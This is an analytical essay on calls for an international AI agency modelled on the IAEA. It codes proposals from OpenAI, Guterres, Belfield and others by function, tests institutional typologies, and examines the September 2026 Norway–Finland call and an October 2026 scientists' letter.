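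The useful evidence on why states joined the NPT comes from those that could have built a weapon. A state with no nuclear programme gives up very little by signing, so the treaty's large membership doesn't answer the question. If capable states tended to join soon after suppliers made civilian help conditional on membership, and those with their own fuel and reactors held out longer, assistance probably mattered most. If they joined when a rival did, or once an ally had promised to defend them, security is the better explanation. Cabinet papers could help show the role of pressure, since they might record what ministers expected to lose by staying out. If assistance was decisive, a typology that separates the fuel bank from the inspections would omit the reason states let inspectors in. Classifying the agency as a monitoring regime would leave out much less if security was decisive.

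## Vague proposals or ill-fitting categories: a test by function

A proposal that names the IAEA could be borrowing its standards, its inspections, its exchange of help for restraint, or some mixture. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay on the UN's possible role, asks what leaders have in mind when they call for a global AI agency and what taxonomy could sort the possible models, but says a short essay can't answer either question in detail. It makes sense to ask the questions in that order, because nobody can classify a proposal without knowing what the body would do.

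Reading the proposals function by function can distinguish between two of the three explanations for the disagreement, vague proposals and ill-fitting categories. Vague proposals will not specify functions. If the problem is instead the categories, the proposals will specify functions clearly, but those functions will fall under several models.

### Ten functions and six rules

The list starts with the eight functions that Ho and colleagues define. Two are broader than they sound, since monitoring compliance includes issuing licences, and controlling inputs includes monitoring models, computing power or data, even without managing them. The list needs two additions. The first, "restrict or sanction", means limiting what someone may do with AI or imposing a consequence for a breach. The second, "respond to emergencies", comes from the typology by Maas and Villalobos.

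The rules for marking a text are:

- Only the passage that calls for the body and describes its work counts.
- "Yes" requires words that give the body the task, even if they say only that it "could" do it.
- "No" requires words that rule the task out or give it to someone else.
- Anything else is "silent".
- A word that covers several functions, such as "manage" or "governance", settles none of them.
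- The name "IAEA" settles nothing either, since the aim is to find out what people mean by it.

One reader drew up these rules for this comparison and applied them, and nobody has checked the marks.

### OpenAI's authority

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an OpenAI post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, says the world will probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power.

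The authority would clearly monitor compliance, because it could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". It would also clearly serve the restricting function, since it could limit how widely companies deploy a system and set the level of security they need. Elsewhere in the post, the founders suggest a collective limit on how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year, with the "backing power" of the new organization.

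The proposal also includes controlling inputs. The founders write that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way", and offer this as a reason to think the idea might work. They don't say who would do the tracking, but the sentence directly follows the list of the authority's powers.

Standard-setting is harder to code. The authority would test for compliance with safety standards, which someone else might have written. But the founders suggest that companies could voluntarily begin with "elements of what such an agency might one day require". An agency that requires things is setting rules, so the proposal gets a "yes" here, though a stricter coder could reasonably mark it "silent".

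Developing frontier AI is a "no", because the post leaves that to companies or to a joint project that major governments might set up. Safety research counts as "silent", because the post calls it an open question that "we and others" are working on, without specifying whether the others include the authority. The post also doesn't mention the authority building consensus, widening access, helping states apply standards or responding to emergencies.

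That makes four yes, one no and five silent. The list of powers ends with "etc.", so leaving a function out doesn't rule it out. The founders are more definite that the authority shouldn't decide what an AI may say or impose licences or audits on models below the threshold. These limits concern which systems and questions the authority would deal with, so they don't change the marks.

### Guterres in June and July

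On 12 June 2023, Guterres was presenting a policy brief on online disinformation when a reporter asked about AI (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He said he would favour an agency inspired by what the IAEA "is today", which at least specifies the present agency rather than the fuel supplier it was meant to be in 1957. Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also has "some regulatory functions", even if limited ones.

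A knowledge-based institution might do research, assess other people's research or train officials. Regulatory functions might mean writing rules, checking compliance or restricting what companies do. Under the rule on broad words, neither phrase identifies a specific function, so all ten cells are coded "silent". A more generous coder might mark consensus-building and standard-setting as "yes". Even then, Ho and colleagues would put the two functions in different models.

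When another reporter mentioned OpenAI's proposal later in the briefing, Guterres replied that the leading developers now said regulation was needed, but that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean", a criticism that could also apply to his own answer.

Five weeks later, Guterres (2023) was more specific. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The entity would "gather expertise and put it at the disposal of the international community", which is a yes for consensus-building, and help countries "maximize the benefits of AI for good", which is a yes for access. It would also run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". "Governance" is too broad to match to a function,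 but monitoring is a yes if he meant monitoring compliance and not just watching for new risks.

He also wanted the entity to support joint research on AI tools for sustainable development. Such work doesn't count as safety research, and the tools needn't be frontier systems. In the same speech he said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, leave "very little trace" when they move around the world, so he probably wasn't thinking of anything like material accounting.

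### The other texts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, called for an international AI agency in April 2023, before OpenAI's founders did. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* proposed a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, companies, non-profits and academia. This description is clearer about who should support the agency than about what it should do. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) reports that Marcus and Reuel suggested the IAEA as a model, or ICAO as "a softer kind of model". They evidently saw the two organizations as alternatives, whereas Ho and colleagues later listed them together.

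Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* devotes a single recommendation to bodies like the IAEA. The words that settle cells in these and the remaining texts are:

| Text | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders (2023) | Standards: "robust safety protocols". Access: "allow all humanity to take advantage of the opportunities" | None |
| Marcus and Reuel (2023) | Safety research: "technical solutions". Standards: each industry has "its own set of guidelines" | None |
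| Future of Life Institute | Access: "promote peaceful uses of AI". Restriction: "ensuring guardrails are enforced" | Monitoring: auditing and licensing belong to "the national level" |
| Chesterman (2021) | Standards: safety standards. Monitoring: tracing "rogue" systems. Restriction: "a graduated approach to enforcement". Emergencies: early notice | None |
| Belfield (2024) | Standards: "frontier AI safeguard standards". Monitoring: "monitoring and inspections". Inputs: audits of chips in data centres. Access: "access and benefit-sharing" | Consensus: left to AI summits and the UN. Developing AI: left to a US-led partnership. Restriction: exporting states withhold chips |

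Some of these marks are debatable. The institute may well have wanted auditing at both the national and the international level, but its recommendation mentions only one. Chesterman's proposal is marked yes for restriction because it uses the word "enforcement", although his list of tasks contains no penalty. Belfield's agency would also promote "frontier AI research", which may or may not be safety research, so that cell is marked neither yes nor no.

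### The marks

In the table below, a dash means that the text does not address the function. The last two rows count the models that cover at least one function marked "yes" for each text. The models of Ho and colleagues have fixed functions, but none covers the two added ones. For *International AI Institutions*, standards and help with applying them count as coordination; monitoring, inputs and restriction count as enforcement; and research and AI development count as joint research. Each of the other three functions has its own model.

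| Function | OpenAI | Guterres, June | Guterres, July | The Elders | Marcus and Reuel | Future of Life Institute | Chesterman | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Build consensus | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | no |
| Develop frontier AI | no | – | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| Widen access | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
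| Set standards | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Help apply standards | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Monitor compliance | yes | – | yes | – | – | no | yes | yes |
| Control inputs | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Restrict or sanction | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | no |
| Respond to emergencies | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| **Functions settled** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
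| **Models touched: Ho and colleagues** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Models touched: Maas and Villalobos** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Standard-setting gets the most yes marks, with five, ahead of monitoring and access with four each, even though people closely associate the IAEA with inspectors. Part of the reason may be that an appeal can easily mention "safety standards", whereas inspections raise the awkward question of who would have to admit the inspectors. No text gives the agency the job of helping states apply standards, although the IAEA's advisory missions do something close to this.

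### How readers fill the silences

The table gives the vagueness explanation a good deal of support. In 54 of its 80 cells, the proposal does not address the function, and only five cells contain a no. Proponents rarely say what their agency would not do, so readers are free to add functions.

Readers added functions to Guterres's June answer. TRT World reported that he had backed an AI "watchdog", a word he didn't use in either answer about the agency. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* says he supported the OpenAI founders' idea. He did support the comparison with the IAEA, but under the rules above, no function is coded "yes" for both his answer and OpenAI's post. The generous coder would find only one shared function, standards.

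Something similar may have happened to The Elders' proposal. Maas and Villalobos put it under enforcement because of its "robust safety protocols", but protocols are rules, so the phrase fits standard-setting at least as well. The proposal sounds like enforcement because The Elders name the NPT and the IAEA as models in the same sentence. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson later described the request as one for "an international AI safety body" and looked forward to the recommendations of the UN's advisory body, so The Elders may have been content to let others choose the functions.

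Translation can add to the ambiguity. The Norwegian site Digi.no reported the September 2026 call by the leaders of Norway and Finland under a headline about international "KI-kontroll" (KI is the Norwegian abbreviation for AI). *Kontroll* can mean control or a check, as in *billettkontroll*, a ticket inspection. Someone who had only the headline couldn't tell whether to classify the initiative as restriction or monitoring.

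A short text may also have a longer proposal behind it. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency, arguing that the technology matters too much to leave to a few companies or powerful states. It gives a reason for having an agency without describing one, but Chesterman had published his list of tasks five years earlier. The marks therefore describe the texts, and are weaker evidence of how far their authors had thought the idea through.

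### What detail does to the classification

The more specific texts are not easier to classify, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Belfield settles seven of the ten functions, more than anyone else, yet his agency overlaps with two of Ho and colleagues' models and three of Maas and Villalobos's. Guterres was more specific in July than in June, and his proposal went from matching no models to overlapping with three in each typology. In July he was welcoming other people's calls, so the two statements aren't quite versions of the same proposal, but the details he added didn't fit a single category.

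This is partly arithmetic, since a text needs at least two yes marks to include functions from two models. But extra functions don't always add models. Three of the functions in OpenAI's post (standards, monitoring and inputs) all belong to the same model, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Belfield's agency has the same three, and Chesterman's has two of them. Ho and colleagues grouped these functions because they expected them to work well together, and OpenAI, Belfield and Chesterman, whose proposals have the most yes marks, seem to agree.

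The proposals from OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and Chesterman each touch only one of Ho and colleagues' models. All three also want the body to restrict or enforce, which is not one of the eight functions. One could object that the misfit comes from adding restriction or enforcement to the list as an extra row. Whether it does depends on whether refusing a licence counts as monitoring or as restriction. PauseAI's agency, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would approve large training runs. Ho and colleagues count licences as monitoring, but an agency that refuses a licence has also stopped a training run, so this power fits two rows even though it is clear. Gomes's proposal of April 2026 is easier to classify, because overseeing computing hardware is plainly a way of controlling inputs.

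If restriction counts as a kind of licensing, OpenAI's authority fits the Advanced AI Governance Organization completely. Chesterman's agency still has one function, issuing emergency notices, that does not fit, and the institute's agency now overlaps with two models. On that reading, of the seven texts that specify anything definite, only OpenAI's fits completely into one of Ho and colleagues' models, and none fits completely into one of Maas and Villalobos's.

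Vagueness therefore explains the different readings of Guterres's June answer well, and probably those of the Elders' call. It is a poor explanation for Belfield's agency, because someone classifying it knows most of its functions and still has to choose between categories.

### Whether 2023 lacked a substantive proposal

Belfield writes that several academics, companies, states and leaders, including the Pope and Guterres, originally proposed an IAEA for AI in mid-2023. He says that there was no "substantive positive proposal at the time" and that critics attacked the suggestion.

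The dates don't quite support Belfield's account. Chesterman proposed his agency in 2021, and it has as many yes marks as Belfield's own. Belfield doesn't cite it among the earlier work on the idea. He does cite Stafford and Trager's 2022 paper, but as part of the "limited additional discussion since" mid-2023. Marcus and Reuel also called for an agency before the summer of 2023.

Belfield's remark is fairer as a description of what the public heard in 2023, at least from Guterres and the Elders. It fits OpenAI's founders less well, since their post also has four yes marks. But they cover those functions in only a few sentences and say almost nothing about membership, why states would join, or how to get from voluntary steps to an international authority. Belfield discusses all of this and also says which tasks belong to other institutions. If "substantive" means a plan of that kind, counting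 functions can't test his claim.

The detailed plan of 2023 came from Trager and colleagues in August, and Belfield himself calls it the most similar substantive proposal. It follows ICAO, IMO and FATF rather than the IAEA. Reuel, one of its corresponding authors, had joined Marcus four months earlier in naming the IAEA and ICAO as alternatives. This suggests that at least one person who invoked the IAEA in an early appeal was open to a quite different institution when it came to the details.

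### What a typology should do

The political scientists David Collier, Jody LaPorte and Jason Seawright set out standards for typologies in *Putting Typologies to Work* (2012). Every case should fit exactly one category, and an author should sort cases along one dimension at a time. If two dimensions matter, the author can cross them in a table, where each cell becomes a type.

For example, one could ask whether a body can inspect and, separately, whether it can itself restrict what others do. The answers give four types that don't overlap. The IAEA inspects but can restrict very little beyond its own assistance. The authority that OpenAI's founders wanted would do both. The IPCC does neither, and the Security Council restricts but relies largely on outside inspectors. Guterres's June agency can't be placed because he said too little about it.

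The typologies of AI institutions relax these conditions in different ways. Ho and colleagues call their list of functions "non-exhaustive", so a case such as emergency response can fall outside it. Their models also overlap, at least for existing institutions, since the IAEA and its fuel bank serve as precedents for two of them.

Maas and Villalobos offer a broader typology, but it mixes dimensions. Some models are defined by an activity, such as joint research, others by the strength of an intervention, such as enforcement, and one by its timing, since it deals with emergencies. A body can do joint research and handle emergencies, so the categories overlap. Even neighbouring models are hard to distinguish. For example, the political consensus model includes harmonising national policies to some degree, which is also a purpose of the coordination model.

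Some of this overlap is reasonable. Grouping functions into a few models creates overlap but gives governments a manageable set of designs to choose from. Treating each of the ten functions as a separate yes-or-no question would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types, most of them empty and none of much use to a government making that choice. Maas and Villalobos were also reviewing other people's proposals, and they couldn't have made their categories tidier than those proposals without leaving things out.

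Ho and colleagues have a further defence, because they call their four models "idealized". An idealized model is a pure case for comparison, and real institutions may resemble it closely or only in part. They also expect the models to work together. For instance, access to the Frontier AI Collaborative's technology could be a reward for states that join a governance regime, and the Collaborative's AI could help monitor compliance.

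This defence is convincing for someone designing an institution, but less so for a reader who wants to know what the IAEA is. When a paper lists the agency as a precedent for a model, most readers will take it as an example of that model rather than as something that resembles the model in one respect.

### An agreement study

One person coded the texts, so the results don't show whether others would mark them the same way. That person also knew what the test was for, chose the texts, and made several close decisions, such as marking OpenAI's post "yes" for standards. The eight texts aren't a random sample, and two have the same author.

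A proper study would use several coders who don't know the hypothesis and can't see each other's marks. The texts could come from the 49 proposals that Maas and Villalobos reviewed and from later ones. One group would mark the functions in each proposal. A second group would receive an agreed list of those functions instead of the original text and assign each proposal to an institutional model. If the first group disagreed, the proposals would be vague. If the first group agreed but the second didn't, the categories would be ill-fitting.

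Simple percentages would exaggerate the agreement, because most cells are silent and coders would often match by luck. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 80 cells as yes and the other 60 as not yes. They agree on 12 of the yes cells and on 52 of the others, which makes 64 of 80, or 80 per cent. But two coders who scattered their marks at random in the same proportions would both say yes in 0.25 × 0.25 of the cells and both say not yes in 0.75 × 0.75, and so agree 62.5 per cent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

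(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders score about halfway between the two, which is much less impressive than 80 per cent agreement sounds. Related measures exist for three or more coders.

The study could also test how much the name affects the coding. Half the coders in the first group would read the proposals as published, and the other half would read copies with "IAEA" and "International Atomic Energy Agency" replaced by "an international agency". If the coders who saw the name marked yes for monitoring noticeably more often, they would be inferring inspectors from the IAEA precedent rather than finding them in the proposals.

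## What the name does in public argument

Someone who calls for an "IAEA for AI" may have chosen the name mainly for its effect on listeners. The name suggests serious danger and past cooperation. It also makes an ambitious idea sound familiar, because the IAEA has existed for decades and most states belong to it.

Speakers can get some of these effects without mentioning the agency. In mid-September 2026 Støre, Norway's prime minister, said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, as Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports. A week later Sam Altman told the UN that countries that compete, and don't always like each other, have sometimes worked together in the face of a powerful new technology, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να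 μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Støre gave a reason to act and Altman a reason for hope, but neither remark describes an institution. The name "IAEA" can suggest both reasons and also refers to a real agency, so it's hard to tell whether a speaker who uses it means to persuade or to describe.

One rough test is to replace the IAEA with ICAO, which also sets standards and audits states but which few people associate with catastrophe. If a speaker's case is just as good for an "ICAO for AI", the name was probably describing functions that the two bodies share. If the case sounds weak, much of its appeal came from the nuclear association. The test fails for anyone who wants inspectors inside data centres, because they have a reason to prefer the IAEA that is based on what it does.

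### What researchers get from the nuclear comparison

To study how researchers use the comparison, Hatz collected 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "atoms for peace", and then followed up their references. She excluded works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI such as autonomous weapons.

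Her central finding is that the comparison has several uses that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology. For example, researchers borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure.

Researchers also look for warnings in nuclear history. Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Researchers can also learn from differences between the two fields. Someone designing AI policy needs to know, for example, if a nuclear policy worked only because uranium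 is a physical material.

The name is used most persuasively to expand what Hatz calls the "policy imagination". Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived one of those plans for emerging technologies. The history makes such ideas respectable to discuss, but it is weak evidence that they would work, since the great powers never agreed on any of the plans. The IAEA is a more reassuring precedent because states did create it, though with much less power than the earlier plans proposed.

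Hatz's selection rules probably favour her conclusion that the comparison is useful. An author who concluded only that nuclear history had nothing to teach would not be among the 43, because that author would have made no recommendation. A prime minister who mentioned the IAEA in an interview would not be included either. The researchers she reviewed develop the comparison over many pages, whereas listeners who hear only the name of a precedent get no theory of deterrence and no account of what went wrong in 1946. The name can still make a bold idea easier to discuss, but this seems to be the only use in her list that doesn't require more than a name.

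### How a comparison can steer a decision

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how historical analogies may have contributed to the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argues that an analogy does six things for a decision-maker. It defines the situation, indicates what is at stake and suggests what to do. It also helps the decision-maker judge whether each option would succeed, whether it would be right, and what dangers it would bring.

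Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam mainly with the Korean War. The comparison suggested that Vietnam was another case of communist aggression across a border and that American troops could stop it. It also gave them a reason to limit the war, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced north. Khong thinks this helps explain why the administration intervened but escalated gradually. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the escalation, argued from France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam that the United States would fail too, but he lost the argument.

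The name "IAEA" can imply that AI has both peaceful and catastrophic uses, that the stakes are as high as in nuclear war, that an international agency should govern it, and that the agency could succeed. A listener who agrees only that AI is dangerous may accept the rest without noticing, even though the right institution for a dangerous technology depends on who makes it, how they make it and what they do with it.

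Sceptics told Khong that politicians decide first and then find an analogy to justify the decision. He replied that officials used the same analogies in private meetings, where they had no public to win over, and that the Korean analogy fitted their chosen option better than the alternatives. The private record is good evidence but not conclusive, since officials also have colleagues to persuade. Comparable evidence for an "IAEA for AI" would come from drafts and private messages. If leaders compared a new body's powers and voting rules with the IAEA's while designing it, the comparison was guiding their thinking, whereas a name used only with journalists was probably meant to explain or persuade.

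Matthijs Maas, first author of *International AI Institutions*, published a separate review in 2023 that collects 55 analogies for AI and discusses what they imply for policy. Hatz cites several of them, including fire, first contact with aliens, the human brain and nuclear fission. Maas argues that metaphors matter from the early development of a technology through to legislation and court rulings. The range of analogies suggests that the nuclear comparison is a choice, since someone who started from the human brain would be unlikely to propose material accounting. Hatz, Maas and Khong did not measure whether naming the IAEA changes support for a proposal, so the name's persuasive effect has to be inferred from texts.

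### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in New York, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The official version is President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
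2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

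The text doesn't mention the IAEA or name any other institution as a model. Each of the three functions has a rough counterpart at the agency, but the differences are considerable:

| What the leaders ask for | Nearest task at the IAEA | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that sets standards | Safety standards | The leaders don't specify whether states would have to follow them |
| An institution that enables verification | Safeguards inspections | "Enable" could mean sending inspectors, or only developing methods for others to use |
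| An institution that convenes states when thresholds are crossed | The Board's reports to the Security Council | The Board reports breaches, but a model could cross a threshold without anyone breaking a rule |
| Access to expertise and evaluation in all regions | Technical cooperation | The leaders give this task to governments and regional organizations |

Under the function test's marking rules, the proposal clearly includes standard-setting and probably includes monitoring. Convening states could count as building consensus or as responding to an emergency, depending on how dangerous the thresholds are. The leaders don't ask for power to restrict or punish anyone, or for control of chips. They also give the institution no promotional work, so it would lack half of the IAEA's dual mandate.

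The 22 signatories on the official list represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen leads the European Commission rather than a country. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives a total of 20 countries, but it counts von der Leyen among their leaders. The signatories from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are foreign ministers.

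Several press outlets reported the 22 leaders who signed as 22 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, or someone may have subtracted the Commission from 22 and overlooked Finland's second signature. The governments of the United States, China, Britain and France were among those that had not signed at the launch (Hindustan Times, 2026).

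### The IAEA in the interviews

The comparison came from the sponsors' interviews. Anews reports that Støre likened the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb told POLITICO that his side's personal preference was something like the IAEA within the UN, but that they had to keep the options open so that people wouldn't reject the idea just because the body would be part of the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that relays the interview, takes this as a reference to President Trump's distrust of the UN.

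Stubb mentions the IAEA here mainly to say where the new body would belong. He doesn't mention inspectors, fuel or standards in the reported remarks. Støre, a fellow sponsor who also compared the proposal with the IAEA, preferred to start elsewhere. He told the same interviewer that he hoped the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the issue, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

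According to the third explanation, speakers add the name to win support. Here, the sponsors may also have left it out of the official text to win support. Stubb's stated worry was about placing the body within the UN, not about the word "IAEA", but naming the agency as the model would have suggested a UN body. If the sponsors left the name out for this reason, they thought it would help with journalists but might put off governments.

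Some newspapers put the IAEA comparison back. DCNews opens by reporting that the signatories propose an agency similar to the one for atomic energy, which attributes one sponsor's preference to all 22. Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report, has a subheading about a proposed international body modelled on the IAEA, although the paragraphs below it correctly attribute the comparison to Stubb. Hindustan Times places the new institution "under the UN framework", a point Stubb wanted to leave open.

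Other reports made the body sound stronger. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* opens by describing a body that would set and apply standards, and the Albanian verb for "apply" can also mean "enforce". The article later quotes the three functions accurately. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a fact box from the Norwegian news agency NTB in which the institution summons states that cross the limits. This sounds more like a hearing for offenders than the meeting described in the official text, which states would hold because a threshold had been crossed, most likely by a company's model.

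The IAEA comparison may have encouraged these readings, but ordinary shortening could also explain them. The NTB box doesn't mention the agency. The name's effect is clearest in the reports that attribute the idea of an IAEA-like body to all the signatories, because those journalists had seen the comparison and extended it to people who hadn't made it.

Guterres, who had named the IAEA as a possible model in June 2023, welcomed the call by repeating its three functions. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports no comparison with the agency, yet a reader could classify the institution in his new statement more easily than the one in his 2023 answer.

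### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story, describes the body by what it would do. It would set industry-wide containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually.

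The letter also demands that developers adopt strict containment immediately, before any such body exists. It calls for frontier models to have no connection to outside networks at first and to be subject to independent oversight. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough.

The summary doesn't compare the body with the IAEA or any other institution. The letter itself may include a precedent, since a news agency could easily have cut one, but readers of the summary can still tell roughly what the body would do. Setting standards is a single function in most typologies. The registry is a little harder to classify, because it could be used to monitor compliance or to help developers learn from each other's accidents.

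If the scientists had compared the registry with the IAEA, the comparison would have been accurate but misleading. The IAEA does keep a database of incidents in which nuclear material has gone missing or turned up where it shouldn't, but most people who heard "IAEA for AI" would think of inspectors before a database.

Describing a proposal by its function also attracts more relevant objections. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Readers can test her claim by comparing the Act with the proposed containment rules, without deciding how much AI resembles uranium.

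### Criticism that misses the proposal

Many critics of an "IAEA for AI" reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In 2023, Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda objected to treating AI like nuclear weapons. According to Hatz's summary, Kaushik and several other critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. The objection has force against a plan to control AI the way states control plutonium, because such a plan would interfere with much ordinary business.

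The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons, has much less force against a body that only writes standards. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and international bodies have set standards for electrical equipment for more than a century without anyone having to show that it resembles nuclear weapons. If a government proposed such a body for AI under the name "IAEA for AI", it would first have to answer objections to inspections and bans it had never proposed, and its supporters could spend the whole debate defending the name.

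The critics aren't wholly to blame, since they are responding to a comparison supporters make. If supporters invoke the IAEA to make AI sound as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it is reasonable for critics to examine whether it is.

Some of the objections that Hatz collects do apply to the September call. One is that AI develops quickly and unpredictably, which is a problem for any body that writes standards. Another is that people disagree about the risks, which matters because the leaders want states to meet when capability thresholds are crossed, and somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough. Both objections would be just as strong if nobody had mentioned the IAEA. The objection about private companies is weaker here, because the leaders address their first request to companies.

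Critics can also reject the likeness between the technologies and still borrow from nuclear policy. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* responds to a declaration that calls for efforts to "disarm" both the nuclear and the AI arms race. It argues that the two need different instruments, since states can reduce and ultimately eliminate nuclear stockpiles, but AI is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations. It still supports practical steps familiar from nuclear risk reduction, such as crisis communications and longer decision times. Those steps depend much more on how rival governments behave under pressure than on the technology in their weapons.

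Shared vocabulary can cause similar confusion. Most readers of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) will take "safeguards" to mean protections in general, but at the IAEA the word means accounts, reports and inspections. A nuclear specialist and a technology reporter could both support "safeguards for AI" and have quite different institutions in mind.

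### The case for leaving it open

Supporters of a vague name can reply that a coalition has to form before it can negotiate details. If the first draft of an appeal contains an inspection procedure, a voting rule and a budget, each gives some government a reason not to sign. A familiar name or a short list of functions lets leaders commit to the general aim and argue about the rest later.

The September coalition formed quickly: Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in, according to Reporter.gr. But Carney had a different institution in mind, a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. The phrase recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which coordinates financial regulators without inspecting banks itself. Carney and Stubb could both sign the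 text because it specified neither model. Carney might not have signed if it had called for an IAEA for AI.

This is better evidence that an open text attracts signatures than that an open name does. The official document leaves a lot undecided but lists three functions, which governments with different models in mind accepted. The sponsors evidently didn't need the name to get those signatures, but they may have needed it to get attention, since a journalist can explain "like the IAEA" in one line. A coalition can also choose a name that implies no particular design. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which Canada published in November, uses the name of a city, which doesn't suggest inspections.

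The drawback of openness is that leaders can sign something that commits them to very little. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen 2026), the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin objects that the call has no real power. Hindustan Times notes that the call isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that when an interviewer asked what a call would change, Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded the point but answered that governments have little choice except to use every diplomatic means they have.

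Leaving open whether the institution would sit within the UN did not win over the United States either. Trump told the UN that his country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, opposed new structures of global governance in general. Since they object to any such structure, this flexibility was unlikely to change their minds, though it may have made signing easier for less hostile governments.

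The sponsors did get a second meeting, which leaders from 31 countries joined online, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. They included Romania's foreign minister, whose country was not on the original list. This suggests that the group was growing, though taking part isn't the same as signing. Experts from interested countries are now to discuss possible international mechanisms, and they will find it harder to avoid choosing a model. A body like Carney's could start with a small staff and regular meetings of national regulators, while an agency with inspectors would need governments to grant it a legal right of entry.
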